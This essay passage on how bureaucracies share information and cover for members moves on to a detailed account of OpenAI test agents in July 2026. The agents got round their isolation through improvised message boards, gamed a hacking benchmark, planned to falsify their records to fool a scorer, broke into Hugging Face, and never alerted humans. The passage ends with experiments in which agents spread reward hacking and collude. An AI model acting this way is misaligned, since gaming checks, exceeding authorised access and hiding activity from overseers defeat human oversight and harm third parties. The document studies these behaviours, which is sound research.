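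A large institution can still know more than any individual. Econlib's *Bureaucratic Information Gathering* describes a trade-off in which a growing bureaucracy collects more information but transmits it less reliably. If a ministry gathers ten times as much as one person could and loses half of it on the way up, the minister still receives five times as much. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, however, argue from a computer simulation that in every organisation control eventually falls so low that the head can no longer find out what is wrong. Weber thought a mature bureaucracy was one of the hardest social structures to destroy. These claims could all be true, because an institution can survive after its head has lost control of it.

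Losing information in this way doesn't make a government safe either, because a minister who doesn't know what a security service is doing cannot stop it.

### What the CIA and the FBI knew

Separate agencies share even less, since each may treat the others as outsiders. The 9/11 Commission found that in 2001 the CIA, the FBI or both had four apparent opportunities to renew the search for Khalid al Mihdhar and Nawaf al Hazmi, two of the future hijackers. The authorities had lost track of them in January 2000, when they flew from Kuala Lumpur to Bangkok and the warning reached Bangkok too late. According to the commission, the head of the CIA's al-Qaeda unit then told his superiors that surveillance in Kuala Lumpur was continuing, perhaps without knowing that the suspects had already scattered.

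The agencies also failed to connect what they knew about Zacarias Moussaoui, who was learning to fly commercial aircraft. The Center for Public Integrity recounts that the FBI thought he might be a jihadist, and that a month before the attacks the CIA called him a possible "suicide hijacker". Yet the CIA did not link him to the warnings it had received about al-Qaeda hijacking planes. The commission blamed, among other things, a culture in which agencies feel they own the information they gather.

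There were other causes besides rivalry. The commission's staff, quoted by Salon (2004), concluded that the FBI had poor analysis, too little training and too little money, and lacked an adequate ability "to know what it knew". Louis Freeh, a former FBI director, replied that the bureau's counterterrorism programme had been very effective given its resources.

Officials then began sharing too much. The 9/11 Commission (2004) observed that by 2004 they were circulating practically every reported threat, "however dubious", even to the president. When officials share everything, someone still has to work out which warnings matter.

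### Why colleagues cover for one another

Two police officers who patrol together every night have good reason to protect each other, because each will need the other's help again. Suppose they take turns getting into trouble. An officer who covers for a partner takes on one unit of risk, and being covered is worth three units. If each officer stops helping a partner who has ever refused to help, covering is worthwhile as long as the chance of still working together at the next incident is at least one in three, which is the risk divided by the benefit. An officer who is about to retire or transfer has less reason to cover for a partner.

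An officer who was present, or who signed a misleading report, may share the blame. Superiors control promotions and may not want a scandal. Many officers feel loyal to the people they work with, particularly in a dangerous job. Weber noted that career officials depend on the organisation for their livelihood and so share an interest in keeping it going.

Other motives lead people to speak up. Some report a colleague out of conscience, which also leads some officials and soldiers to refuse unlawful orders. Others want a rival's job, or fear punishment if someone else talks first. Governments can also pay for information. PolicyRisk's *Federal Whistleblower Protections* (2026) explains that the US False Claims Act lets private individuals sue over fraud against the government and financially rewards those who expose it.

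### Codes of silence

Kutnjak Ivković, Haberfeld and Peacock (2018), in *Decoding the Code of Silence*, define the police version of this loyalty, the code of silence, as an informal prohibition on reporting the misconduct of fellow officers. Officers do not apply it to all misconduct equally. In a survey of 30 US police agencies, summarised by the Justice Department's Office of Justice Programs, officers considered 11 hypothetical cases. Most said they would not report a colleague for accepting free meals, running a security business off duty or having a minor accident while driving drunk, but most said they would report one who took a bribe, stole from a found wallet or beat a car thief after a chase. The agencies also differed greatly, so the code does not come simply from being a police officer.

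These answers described what officers *would* do, and people tend to describe themselves as braver than they are. The National Institute of Ethics' *Police Code of Silence* (2000) instead drew on 509 officers who admitted deliberately withholding information about misconduct. Their reasons for staying silent included that the guilty officer would face discipline or dismissal (88 answers), that the witness would be fired (73) or "blackballed" (59), and that the administration would do nothing anyway (54).

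All 509 officers had kept silent, so their answers can't be used to estimate how common silence is, but they do show where some of the pressure comes from. Leaders made up 73% of the people who pressed officers to keep quiet. The officers had served an average of 8.2 years when they first took part in a cover-up, so most were experienced enough to know the rules, and they had colleagues to protect and careers they could lose.

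There is also evidence against a general code of silence. In another survey published by the Office of Justice Programs, most police officers believed their colleagues would report misconduct. But in 2026, officers who answered a survey by the Police Federation of England and Wales linked their reluctance to report wrongdoing to fear, uncertainty and lack of support, and nearly one in ten did not know where to turn.

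### What happens to whistleblowers

Civil servants who report wrongdoing do not always suffer for it. In a 1980 survey of US federal employees, 55% of those who had reported something and had been identified believed that nothing had happened to them as a result, and about 11% said they had received credit (Merit Systems Protection Board, *Blowing the Whistle in the Federal Government*, 1984).

Retaliation is still a concern. Whistleblower Network News' *Growing number of federal employees report an increase in discrimination* reports that in a later survey of 14,000 federal employees, 14.3% perceived reprisals for whistleblowing in 2016, up from 8.1% in 2010. These percentages cover everyone surveyed, most of whom had probably never blown a whistle, so they don't measure a whistleblower's chance of punishment. By 2021 employees were reporting fewer banned personnel practices overall, according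 to Government Executive's *Feds Reported ‘Notable Levels’ of Perceived Banned Personnel Practices in 2021* (2023). The board warned that the surveys measure perceptions and cannot establish what actually happened.

Perceptions matter, though, because potential whistleblowers act on them. The Merit Systems Protection Board compared surveys from 1992 and 2010 and concluded that employees are more likely to report a problem to management when they believe management wants to know and will act on it. This fits the police evidence, since a chief who presses officers to keep quiet teaches them that management doesn't want to know.

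Protection for whistleblowers also depends on who holds power. The campaign group PEER noted in *Whistleblowing Surges as Avenues for Relief Dwindle* (June 2025) that federal employees' reports of wrongdoing and of retaliation were both rising steeply. The White House had meanwhile removed the heads of the agencies that protect whistleblowers, including the Merit Systems Protection Board. The rise in reports could reflect more wrongdoing or more willingness to speak, but employees have a stronger reason to stay silent when they have no independent body to appeal to.

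### Olson's free-rider problem

Even people who want the same thing may fail to work for it. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). If a group obtains a common good, such as cleaner air or a pay rise for everyone in a trade, members enjoy it whether or not they helped, so each is better off letting the others do the work.

Suppose a contribution costs one member *c* and produces a total benefit *B*, which all *n* members share equally. The contributor gets back *B*/*n*, and so gains only if *B*/*n* is greater than *c*. If an evening of campaigning costs a worker £20 in lost time and raises the staff's combined pay by £200, a worker in an office of five gets back £40 and has a reason to campaign. In a ministry of 1,000 people, the same worker gets back 20p, so nobody has a selfish reason to start campaigning, even though all 1,000 would gain if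 everyone did.

Olson concluded that large groups need either coercion or selective rewards, meaning benefits that go only to those who contribute, to get members to contribute. A trade union may offer insurance only to its members, or win an agreement that everyone in the workplace must join. States collect taxes by force because even very patriotic citizens do not donate enough to fund a state. People sometimes contribute without such incentives, as when they vote or give blood, so Olson's argument describes a strong tendency rather than a law.

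The free-rider problem discourages members of an institution from sharing information, but it can also help protect members who break the rules. Sharing information takes work, and the officials Rogger and Somani studied had reason to leave that work to colleagues. Keeping quiet about misconduct takes no work, whereas reporting it places a burden on the witness and benefits everyone who wants an honest police force, including the officers who said nothing. Each witness can wait for another to come forward, so silence can persist without any oath of loyalty or plan to protect the guilty, even in a department where most officers would like the corruption to end. An active cover-up is harder to maintain, because people have to forge records and tell consistent lies.

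Governments also benefit when their opponents free-ride. Econlib's *Gordon Tullock* summarises Tullock's argument that one person's decision to join a revolution barely changes its chance of success. A rebel risks prison, but if the revolution succeeds, everyone benefits, whether or not they joined. The government can pay soldiers and punish opponents individually, so it can hold together against a much larger population that would like it gone.

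### When governments fit the premise

Governments share information most reliably when it concerns things that can be counted, stays within one agency and reaches managers who check it. They are much less reliable at sharing bad news, details of how staff behave and secrets that another agency regards as its own. Officials also protect one another, especially when the misconduct is minor, when they depend on each other and when their leaders discourage complaints. They do so less when the offence is serious, when they expect to stop working together, or when an independent body will listen to witnesses and protect them.

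The premise is therefore true of many offices and units but much less true of a government as a whole. When a large government does act together, salaries, promotions and the threat of punishment are much of the reason, and whoever controls these incentives can also use them to turn officials against one another. A group of AI agents might not need such incentives, since the OpenAI agents of July 2026 worked for one another without evident free-riding and did not report one another to humans.

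## How 1,200 AI agents organised themselves in July 2026

Governments hold their members together with salaries, promotions and the threat of punishment. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, had none of these, but within a few days they had coordinators, assignments, mailboxes and rules for stopping one another's work. The warning about AI groups depends on the assumption that AI agents share information and protect one another. These agents are a good test of that assumption because they left an unusually detailed record.

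The fullest account comes from two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and published their findings on 26 August 2026, the same day OpenAI published its own.

### An impossible test

On 7 July, OpenAI began giving tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent received a piece of software with one specified flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string of characters called the flag. Each agent was told that any other method would count as a failure. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to find out what the models could do at their best, and it intended every agent to work alone. About 95% of the agents in the later attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release.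 The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its tasks have no solution, because the specified flaw can't be used to reach the flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that these 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. An agent with an unsolvable task could have days of computing time and no legitimate way to use it. OpenAI also found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the others. The 1,200 agents that organised themselves were therefore a small share of those running, and mostly ones that had kept working on tasks they couldn't solve.

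The agents got round their isolation by leaving messages in a shared service that OpenAI had provided for installing software. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* traces the practice to 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note asking others for a missing file. More notes followed and grew into a message board. OpenAI erased that board in early July when it rebuilt the service after an outage, but agents set up new ones within days.

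The internal model was trained while the first message board existed, so the habit of using one may have survived the loss of the files, as it did with Weber's officials. OpenAI found that training had in rare cases reinforced the use of improvised channels, and thinks this probably made the model more likely to come up with the idea of a message board.

### A founder and a successor

Late on 8 July, an agent that had named itself PHASEONE10841 after its task concluded that the task was impossible and posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One newcomer wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

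Most of the messages shared information or ideas. METR counted about 37,400 of these, along with 19,300 questions and requests, 6,700 results, and only 3,800 messages about coordination. The agents also cooperated to develop a universal cheat within four hours. One agent suggested a way to calculate the flag for any task, and another confirmed it by comparing the calculated flag with one it had really captured.

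About ten hours after the board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger computing budget. It asked for the founder's notes. The founder compressed its findings and a list of unfinished projects into a file and posted it, which let the newcomer skip an inspection the founder had already made. This was much like an official inheriting a predecessor's files, except that nobody appointed the newcomer and the founder kept working for some time afterwards.

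The successor soon began to delegate, complaining in its reasoning of "too many duplicate efforts". It sent out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Of 30 agents METR picked at random, nine had at some point received work that originated with the successor.

The agents seem to have been organised more loosely than the "sprawling hierarchy" under a "new boss" that Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) described. While the successor was active, it sent only about 10% of the assignments on the board, and it had no way to pay, promote or dismiss other agents. An agent that ignored an assignment lost nothing except, perhaps, the help of the others.

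### Mailboxes, holds and signatures

The board became so crowded that a list of its top-level entries ran to 14 megabytes. On the evening of 9 July one agent set up a mailbox, a separate place where others could leave it messages, and announced this to everyone. Nobody used it. About five hours later a second agent set up its own mailbox, apparently without knowing of the first. It tried to reply to a teammate the same way, found that the teammate had no mailbox, and went back to the main board. Some hours later the teammate wrote to the second agent's mailbox, and by the next day the teammate had a mailbox too. Agents in other teams then began setting up mailboxes. By the end of 13 July agents had sent about 19,500 messages through mailboxes, although nobody had ordered them to.

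The agents also developed rules for sharing resources. They used HOLD to ask others to leave something alone and VETO to object to a proposal, and they called the agent in charge of a resource or project its "owner". In one team, only one agent, which METR calls B, was allowed to write to a certain store. The file that B kept there disappeared, and B did not answer messages. A teammate, D, had a copy but hesitated to break the rule. "Is violating single writer worse than missing?" it wrote. D looked for a precedent and found that another agent had once waited and then stepped in. So D announced a countdown to give the others time to object, heard nothing, and replaced the file. When B came back, it thanked D for taking over.

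Rules of this kind worked only when agents chose to follow them. One agent proposed a riskier step, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and took their silence as permission. Another posted a HOLD and later found that someone had changed its work anyway. It reasoned that whoever did so was either "reckless or malign", in METR's paraphrase. OpenAI quotes an agent complaining that others had ignored its requests to pause and were blocking its team's queue. A ministry official with the same complaint could have appealed to a superior.

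On 13 July an agent admitted that it had mistakenly posted under another agent's name and set off an action that nobody wanted. The board let anyone post under any name, so some agents began adding cryptographic signatures to important messages. Only the holder of a secret key can produce such a signature, but others can check it. By the end of the day 19 agents had published keys for checking their signatures and had signed 429 messages. At least one agent then acted on a signed message without checking the signature. A later wave of agents found the board and took up the practice, so the rule outlived some of the members who made it, as an institution's rules do.

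The evidence that the agents shared information is very strong because it doesn't depend on why they did so. The messages exist, and other agents visibly used them. METR picked 100 messages at random and traced 99 of them to agents whose records it had.

Sharing also took little effort, since an agent that had already made a discovery could post it in one line. This weakened the temptation to free-ride that Olson described. METR did not notice agents trying to free-ride on others' work, although the agents preferred projects that might help with their own tasks, and a few worked only on such projects.

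### Why 700 agents attacked Hugging Face

With the universal cheat, any agent could now calculate its flag and submit it. But agents had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a scorer would check their records to see whether they had found the flag in the intended way. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen a calculated flag, because they expected the scorer to notice and disqualify it. Most of the large projects on the board were attempts to deceive this scorer, and several involved falsifying the agents' own records.

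The agents thought Hugging Face might hold records of other attempts at the test, which could show them how the scorer worked. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next morning it found a way to read files on the company's servers, and hundreds of agents stopped their other work to join the attack. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board took part, some only briefly, and later arrivals brought the total to about 700. They specialised in different "lanes", and new coordinators assigned the work. Among other things, they downloaded four private code repositories.

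The attack faded early on 12 July, when many agents stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that METR's analysis ranked as the attack's leading coordinators. METR thinks some outside process shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

METR used AI systems to tag the reasons 100 agents gave in their reasoning for joining the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could receive several tags.

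| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to hack | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

About 60 of the 100 joined mainly to learn about the scorer, and about 30 to find solutions or records. This suggests that most agents joined because they had the same problem and the attack might solve it. A shared problem can lead agents to cooperate without any loyalty to one another. They also needed few orders, since only a quarter cited an assignment.

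The table's ranking is probably more reliable than its exact numbers, because METR had no time to check the tags closely. The table also covers only the decision to join the attack. On other projects, agents did things that offered them no benefit.

### Volunteers for "permadeath"

Some experiments could ruin an agent's chance of passing. One kind required an agent to disable the software it had to hack, in the hope that an easier version would replace it. If no replacement appeared, the agent would have nothing left to work on. Another kind sent information back to the board only after the agent had submitted its answer and stopped running, so the agent itself could never use the result.

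Early on 9 July one agent volunteered to try to force a restart of its own system. It announced the experiment, then fell silent. Over the next ten minutes the others grew concerned, declared the loss permanent and warned everyone not to repeat the test. That evening, during another risky experiment, seven agents stopped running within five minutes, and an agent told the rest to stop. METR did not confirm that the experiment had caused this, but no more than four agents stopped in any other five-minute period in the surrounding 16 hours.

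At first agents volunteered as test subjects. Later the successor put some long-running agents in charge of finding subjects, preferably ones with little computing budget left, and these recruiters could be insistent. One agent would allow a test subject to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". Another agent, KAM1196A, promised to run an experiment and then tried to delay it by two hours. A recruiter told KAM1196A that it was poisoned anyway and that the result would save hundreds of others. KAM1196A wrote that its "gut" was against throwing away its remaining budget, but that fairness required it to keep its word. It seems to have gone ahead, although METR is not certain. A third agent, which had a very large budget left, worried about forfeiting its chance but agreed when others told it to sacrifice itself at once.

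Minutes before submitting its own answer, however, the agent that invented one of these experiments removed the test it had prepared. It estimated a more than 10% chance that the test would spoil its result, and thought the group would learn too little to justify the risk.

Several explanations fit at least some of these cases. The simplest is that the volunteers had little to lose. Suppose a poisoned agent thinks it has a 2% chance of passing, and that an experiment has a 10% chance of finding a trick that would let 300 others pass. The experiment is worth 30 expected passes to the group, so the agent would volunteer if it valued another agent's pass at more than 1/1,500 of its own. With a 50% chance of passing, the threshold would be 1/60, 25 times as high. This explains why recruiters looked for agents that were poisoned or nearly out of budget, and why the inventor, who still expected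 to pass, drew back.

Training is another possible explanation. OpenAI trains its models to divide work among several agents, and believes this led to the improvised channels. If it also rewarded teams for their total score, an agent that gave up its own pass so that two failing teammates could pass would have earned a higher reward. The habit might then persist in a test that scored each agent separately. OpenAI withheld some details of how it trained the internal model, so outsiders cannot check this.

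METR notes that agents may also have taken messages on the board for orders, and one volunteer wrote that it should "obey collective". This explanation fits the cases with recruiters better than the early ones, in which agents volunteered unprompted. Reciprocity explains less, because an agent that stops running, unlike a police officer who covers for a partner, cannot receive a favour in return.

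### Scruples and a vetoed email

The agents generally knew that the attack was outside their task. One noted this, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR describes one agent that judged the activity malicious and refused altogether. METR may have missed other refusals, because it searched only 10 to 30 records for signs that agents knew they were doing wrong. OpenAI quotes others that "walked away", including one that called the attack "clearly unethical".

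An agent could also set aside its scruples because another agent told it to go ahead. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent, which also had no right to permit the attack, posted GO with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and continued.

On one occasion the group held back. An agent found that it could send email from a system the group had broken into, and considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It asked the board to approve or veto the email. Another agent vetoed it as social engineering (manipulating people to get access), and the first agent complied. The agent that vetoed the email had the same name as the one that had found the Hugging Face credentials. If they were the same agent, it objected to misleading a person but not to breaking into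 a company.

### Nobody told a human

METR searched all of its roughly 1,300 records for agents that considered alerting humans to what was happening. It found between three and six, and none of them alerted a human. One reasoned that it was not its task to report exposed credentials. Others saw no way to reach anyone and did not look for one. Some posted warnings on the message board instead, as if it were the proper authority.

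Most agents never raised the question of reporting the activity, and METR did not report that any kept quiet for fear of punishment, although from outside this looks like a police code of silence. The agents wrote a lot about deceiving the automated scorer but very little about deceiving people. Their silence was not the only reason the activity continued, since an OpenAI team had seen an agent using a message board in late May.

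The evidence for mutual protection is mixed. Agents warned newcomers not to look at the calculated flag, told one another which experiments were fatal, and shared tools for falsifying records. At least 7% of the agents METR studied managed to use these tools. But agents also persuaded one another to try experiments that ended their runs. Governments, too, both protect their soldiers and send them into battle, but a group that sacrifices its members for a project does not exist mainly to protect them.

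### A check that did not exist

The agents spent days trying to deceive a scorer that did not exist. OpenAI's version of the test checked only whether the flag was right, so any agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had calculated. OpenAI concludes that this work did not improve their scores.

The mistake survived because an agent stopped running once it submitted an answer, so it could not report whether it had passed. The founder wrote in its notes that the scorer was strict, and the successor built its projects on that claim. Unlike the whispered messages in Tullock's comparison, the claim was passed on accurately, but it was wrong from the start.

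Other beliefs were easier to test, and the agents corrected some of them. The group was good at correcting an error when the evidence reached the board. When their systems restarted without warning, one agent blamed a shortage of memory, but others reported restarts that did not fit that explanation. Another agent predicted when the next wave of restarts would come, and the others dismissed its theory when the wave failed to arrive. Eventually an agent built an automatic log of the restarts.

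METR judges that the agents reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a long time. It also says it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

### AI analysts and written reasons

METR had too much material to read, so it relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. They produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that the investigators sometimes missed for a while. They also often adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying, which may have made the group look better coordinated or better intentioned than it was. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled the investigators.

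Anyone with the data can count messages or check a signature, but motives are harder to establish. They are inferred from what the agents wrote in their reasoning, which may not show what caused their actions. Many published excerpts are also paraphrases, because OpenAI limited the number of direct quotations.

OpenAI had trained these models to collaborate, so the case shows that agents with such training can organise themselves like this when nobody intends it, but not that AI agents in general would.

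### Macedon or Walter Mitty

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the agents a civilisation and compared the founder to Philip of Macedon and the successor to Philip's son Alexander. Semafor's *OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack reveals questions about AI predictability* (2026) calls the label controversial and suggests it caught on because the messages looked like people talking.

Venkatesh Rao objects to this reading in an AI-assisted essay in his newsletter, Contraptions. He compares such readings to James Thurber's character Walter Mitty, who drives past a hospital and imagines himself a great surgeon. A real resemblance reminds people of a familiar story, and they add details from the story that nobody observed. For example, the founder did hand over its work, but that does not show that the successor had Alexander's ambition. Rao makes the same objection to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who saw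 signs of functional decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if deciding for every agent that reasons as it does. Rao says that habits of teamwork or imitation of familiar roles could produce the same behavior.

Rao is almost as critical of those who see only a security failure. He cites the security engineer Heidy Khlaaf, who stresses that OpenAI ran persistent agents with reduced safeguards in a poorly isolated system. Rao accepts this, but points out that an organisation built on ordinary software flaws need not be ordinary itself, just as the chemistry of scent trails does not fully explain an ant colony. He concludes that the agents clearly made their own plans and to some extent organised themselves, but that nobody has shown they invented an ultimate goal of their own.

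Rao's reading fits the evidence better than Patel's. The agents' projects led back to the test they started with, and the successor appeared to lose interest in Hugging Face when it found no connection to its task. On either reading, though, the messages show handovers, rules and a division of labour.

Rao also proposes an experiment to settle part of the dispute. Researchers could fix the security failures, give many agents hard, separate tasks and a safe place to leave messages, and see whether the agents organise themselves again. If they did, poor security would explain how the agents escaped but not why they formed a group.

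## Experiments on collusion and loyalty among AI agents

The OpenAI agents of July 2026 had learned teamwork in training, could read one another's messages and mostly faced the same problem. Any of these conditions could explain why they helped one another. In an experiment, researchers can remove one condition and see whether the agents still cooperate.

### Four explanations

*Imitation* means an agent does what it has seen others do. *Obedience* means it treats another agent's message as an instruction. *Reward for teamwork* means the agent has earned points for cooperating, either in training or in the task itself. *Concern for peers* means what happens to another agent affects its choices, even when it gains nothing and nobody has asked it to help.

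An agent might hide a colleague's failed test from a supervisor for several reasons. An imitator would do this only after seeing others do it, and an obedient agent only when told to. An agent that wanted points would stop when hiding failures no longer earned any. An agent that cared about its colleague might hide the failure even without an example, an instruction or a reward.

Training complicates every test of this kind, because removing the rewards from a task does not remove habits the model has already learned. Companies also rarely publish exactly what they rewarded during training.

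### Agreeing on a letter

The simplest experiments are about conventions, such as which side of the road to drive on, where agreement matters more than the choice itself. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested groups of 24 agents running on large language models (LLMs). In each round, two agents picked at random each chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if they chose the same letter and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent could see its last five rounds, but the instructions never mentioned a group. The whole group still settled on a single letter with all four models tested, which were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama. Groups of up to 200 agents also settled on a single letter.

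The groups also developed preferences that their members lacked. Llama 3.1 agents with no memory chose M over Q 50.8% of the time, which is close enough to half to be chance. By the third round, the figure was 56%. The agents were reacting differently to mirror-image histories. An agent that had played M against a partner's Q, and then Q against a partner's M, chose M next 85% of the time. With the two letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. As with the three judges, nobody could have predicted the group's choice from the members' initial views.

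A few agents could sometimes overturn a convention by always playing the other letter. Overturning it took 2% of the group in one Llama 3 test and 67% in one Llama 2 test.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the agents may have been repeating material about such games from their training data. They showed the rules to 14 models, and most identified a coordination game in which a player should repeat a choice that has just worked. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that the models they questioned all treated the game as one against a single partner. If every agent had stuck to the first letter that worked, different pairs would have settled on different letters and the group would never have agreed. This is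 a good defence of the claim that the group's agreement was unplanned, but it doesn't show where the individual agents' habits came from.

The agents saw one another's choices but exchanged no messages, so obedience cannot explain the result. Concern for the partner isn't needed to explain it either, because each agent earned points for itself by matching. The design cannot show whether the agents were imitating their partners or pursuing points, since copying partners was also the way to win.

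In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) removed the points and the memory. They showed one agent at a time a list of what all the others had chosen, "k" or "z", and asked which it wanted to support. In groups of 50, agents running on GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus became unanimous in all 20 runs, while those running on GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku never did.

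Let *m* be the share of the group choosing k minus the share choosing z. The probability that an agent chooses k is then roughly

*P* = ½[1 + tanh(*βm*)],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and *β*, the "majority force", measures how strongly a model follows the majority. In a group split 30 to 20 in favour of k, *m* is 0.2. An agent with *β* = 0 tosses a coin, one with *β* = 1 chooses k 60% of the time, and one with *β* = 3.75 does so 82% of the time. Physicists use the same formula to describe how the atoms in a magnet line up.

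A group of *N* agents quickly becomes unanimous only if *β* is above about ½ ln *N*, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models *β* also falls as the group grows, which limits how large a group can be and still quickly become unanimous. De Marzo and colleagues estimate this limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group they studied.

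Imitation is the best explanation because the agents had no points to win, no messages to obey and no peers to help. The evidence for the largest groups is thin, since De Marzo and colleagues ran GPT-4 Turbo only once with 1,000 agents. Their prompt also called the other agents "friends", which might encourage agreement, although rewording it made little difference to the most advanced models. The agents gained or lost nothing by their choice, so none had a reason to resist the majority. De Marzo says in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) that the study found "a basic ingredient" of cooperation but did not show that agents can cooperate on complicated jobs.

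### A test that says two plus two is five

Copying is more worrying when agents copy behavior that their instructions forbid. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. If a calculator test required 2 + 2 to equal 5, for example, an agent could cheat by writing a program that returned 5 for that sum. The instructions prohibited cheating and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't do the task properly. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six main models, and recorded the designs and predictions beforehand.

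When agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, which an automatic check labelled "accepted" if they passed the tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Part of that gap may be due to the problems rather than the teammates, because Vaid did not choose who saw a cheat in these teams, and some problems may have been easier to cheat on than others. In a later experiment, he planted the cheats himself, and the effect was still very large. With GPT-5.6 Luna, 44% of agents cheated even when the record contained no cheat, and 96% cheated when it contained one accepted cheat. An accepted cheat also made GPT-4.1 agents cheat far more often (86% of them, up from 9%), and GPT-5.6 Terra agents did so 58% of the time instead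 of 17%.

One sentence, which told teams that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, explains much of that 44%. When Vaid gave this sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. Among team agents with an empty record and no such sentence, only 4 of 68 did. The agents apparently took a description of the check as permission to pass it by any means.

They paid much less attention to encouragement from a teammate. In one experiment the cheater recommended its approach in the team chat, and 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 of 84 when it said nothing. This is evidence against the idea that agents cheated out of obedience to other agents. They did respond to other kinds of message, since only 18 of 84 cheated when an honest agent warned the team that the test was faulty and restated the rule.

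Concern for peers doesn't explain the copying either, because copying a cheat did nothing for the agent that had written it, and the teams had no joint score. That leaves imitation. Agents could have copied a cheat because its acceptance showed that the system tolerated cheating, or because it showed them how to pass a test that every correct program failed. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record included a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, so approval mattered. But most agents also copied cheats labelled "rejected", so the method mattered too. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated.

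Agents could also learn from other agents' failures. In another experiment, agents saw the work of six honest teammates whose correct code had failed. About 14% of the agents who saw this work cheated, although they had no cheat to copy, compared with none in teams of the same size with an empty record.

Vaid tested how far cheating could spread from one agent, using 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels, and one planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% of agents in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This comparison is weaker evidence that cheating spreads between neighbours than the label experiments, because only the planted agent was told to cheat. When honest agents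 posted warnings, cheating reached only 12% after three rounds.

Warnings worked best when they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted. Human whistleblowers face a similar difficulty when they object to something that management has approved.

The cheating sometimes carried over to new work. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, even though the record was now empty. Among agents whose first record had also been empty, 32% did. Most of this difference disappeared when a new agent took over with only its predecessor's notes. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

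Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Other Claude models may not behave this way. Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 in a different setting. Vaid's own experiments all used programming problems with one faulty test. He planted the first cheat in most experiments, and about 80% of the agents ran on a single model. The experiments show more clearly how cheating spreads once it appears than how often it would appear in ordinary work.

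### Alice, Bob and the 200-character limit

Vaid's agents mostly copied one another, but Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, studied agents whose rule-breaking benefited them both, and tried to make them stop. He used a game designed by Shi, Zhang and Yang in which two agents, Alice and Bob, each check a piece of software for bugs and then judge whether the other did so correctly. One rule allows an agent to accept its partner's work only after reading the complete log of it. The logs run to at least 2,000 characters, but the agents can send only 200 characters at a time, in two rounds, so an agent that follows the rule has to reject all of its partner's work.

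The rewards favour breaking the rule. An agent gets 10 points if it judges its partner's work correctly, and another 10 if its partner judges its work correctly. If partners do their work correctly 80% of the time, accepting earns an average of 8 points for the verdict and rejecting earns 2. Cahyono counts a round as collusive when both agents accept. "Collusion" is a strong word for this, and he regards accepting a summary as a reasonable adaptation to a rule that nobody can follow. He is more concerned about what happens when the reason for accepting summaries is gone.

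He took 15 pairs from each of three models, saved each pair's history once each agent had accepted the other's work twice, and restarted each history under different conditions. Because the restarted versions shared the same history, differences between them are unlikely to come from the pairs themselves. The table shows the share of later rounds in which both agents accepted.

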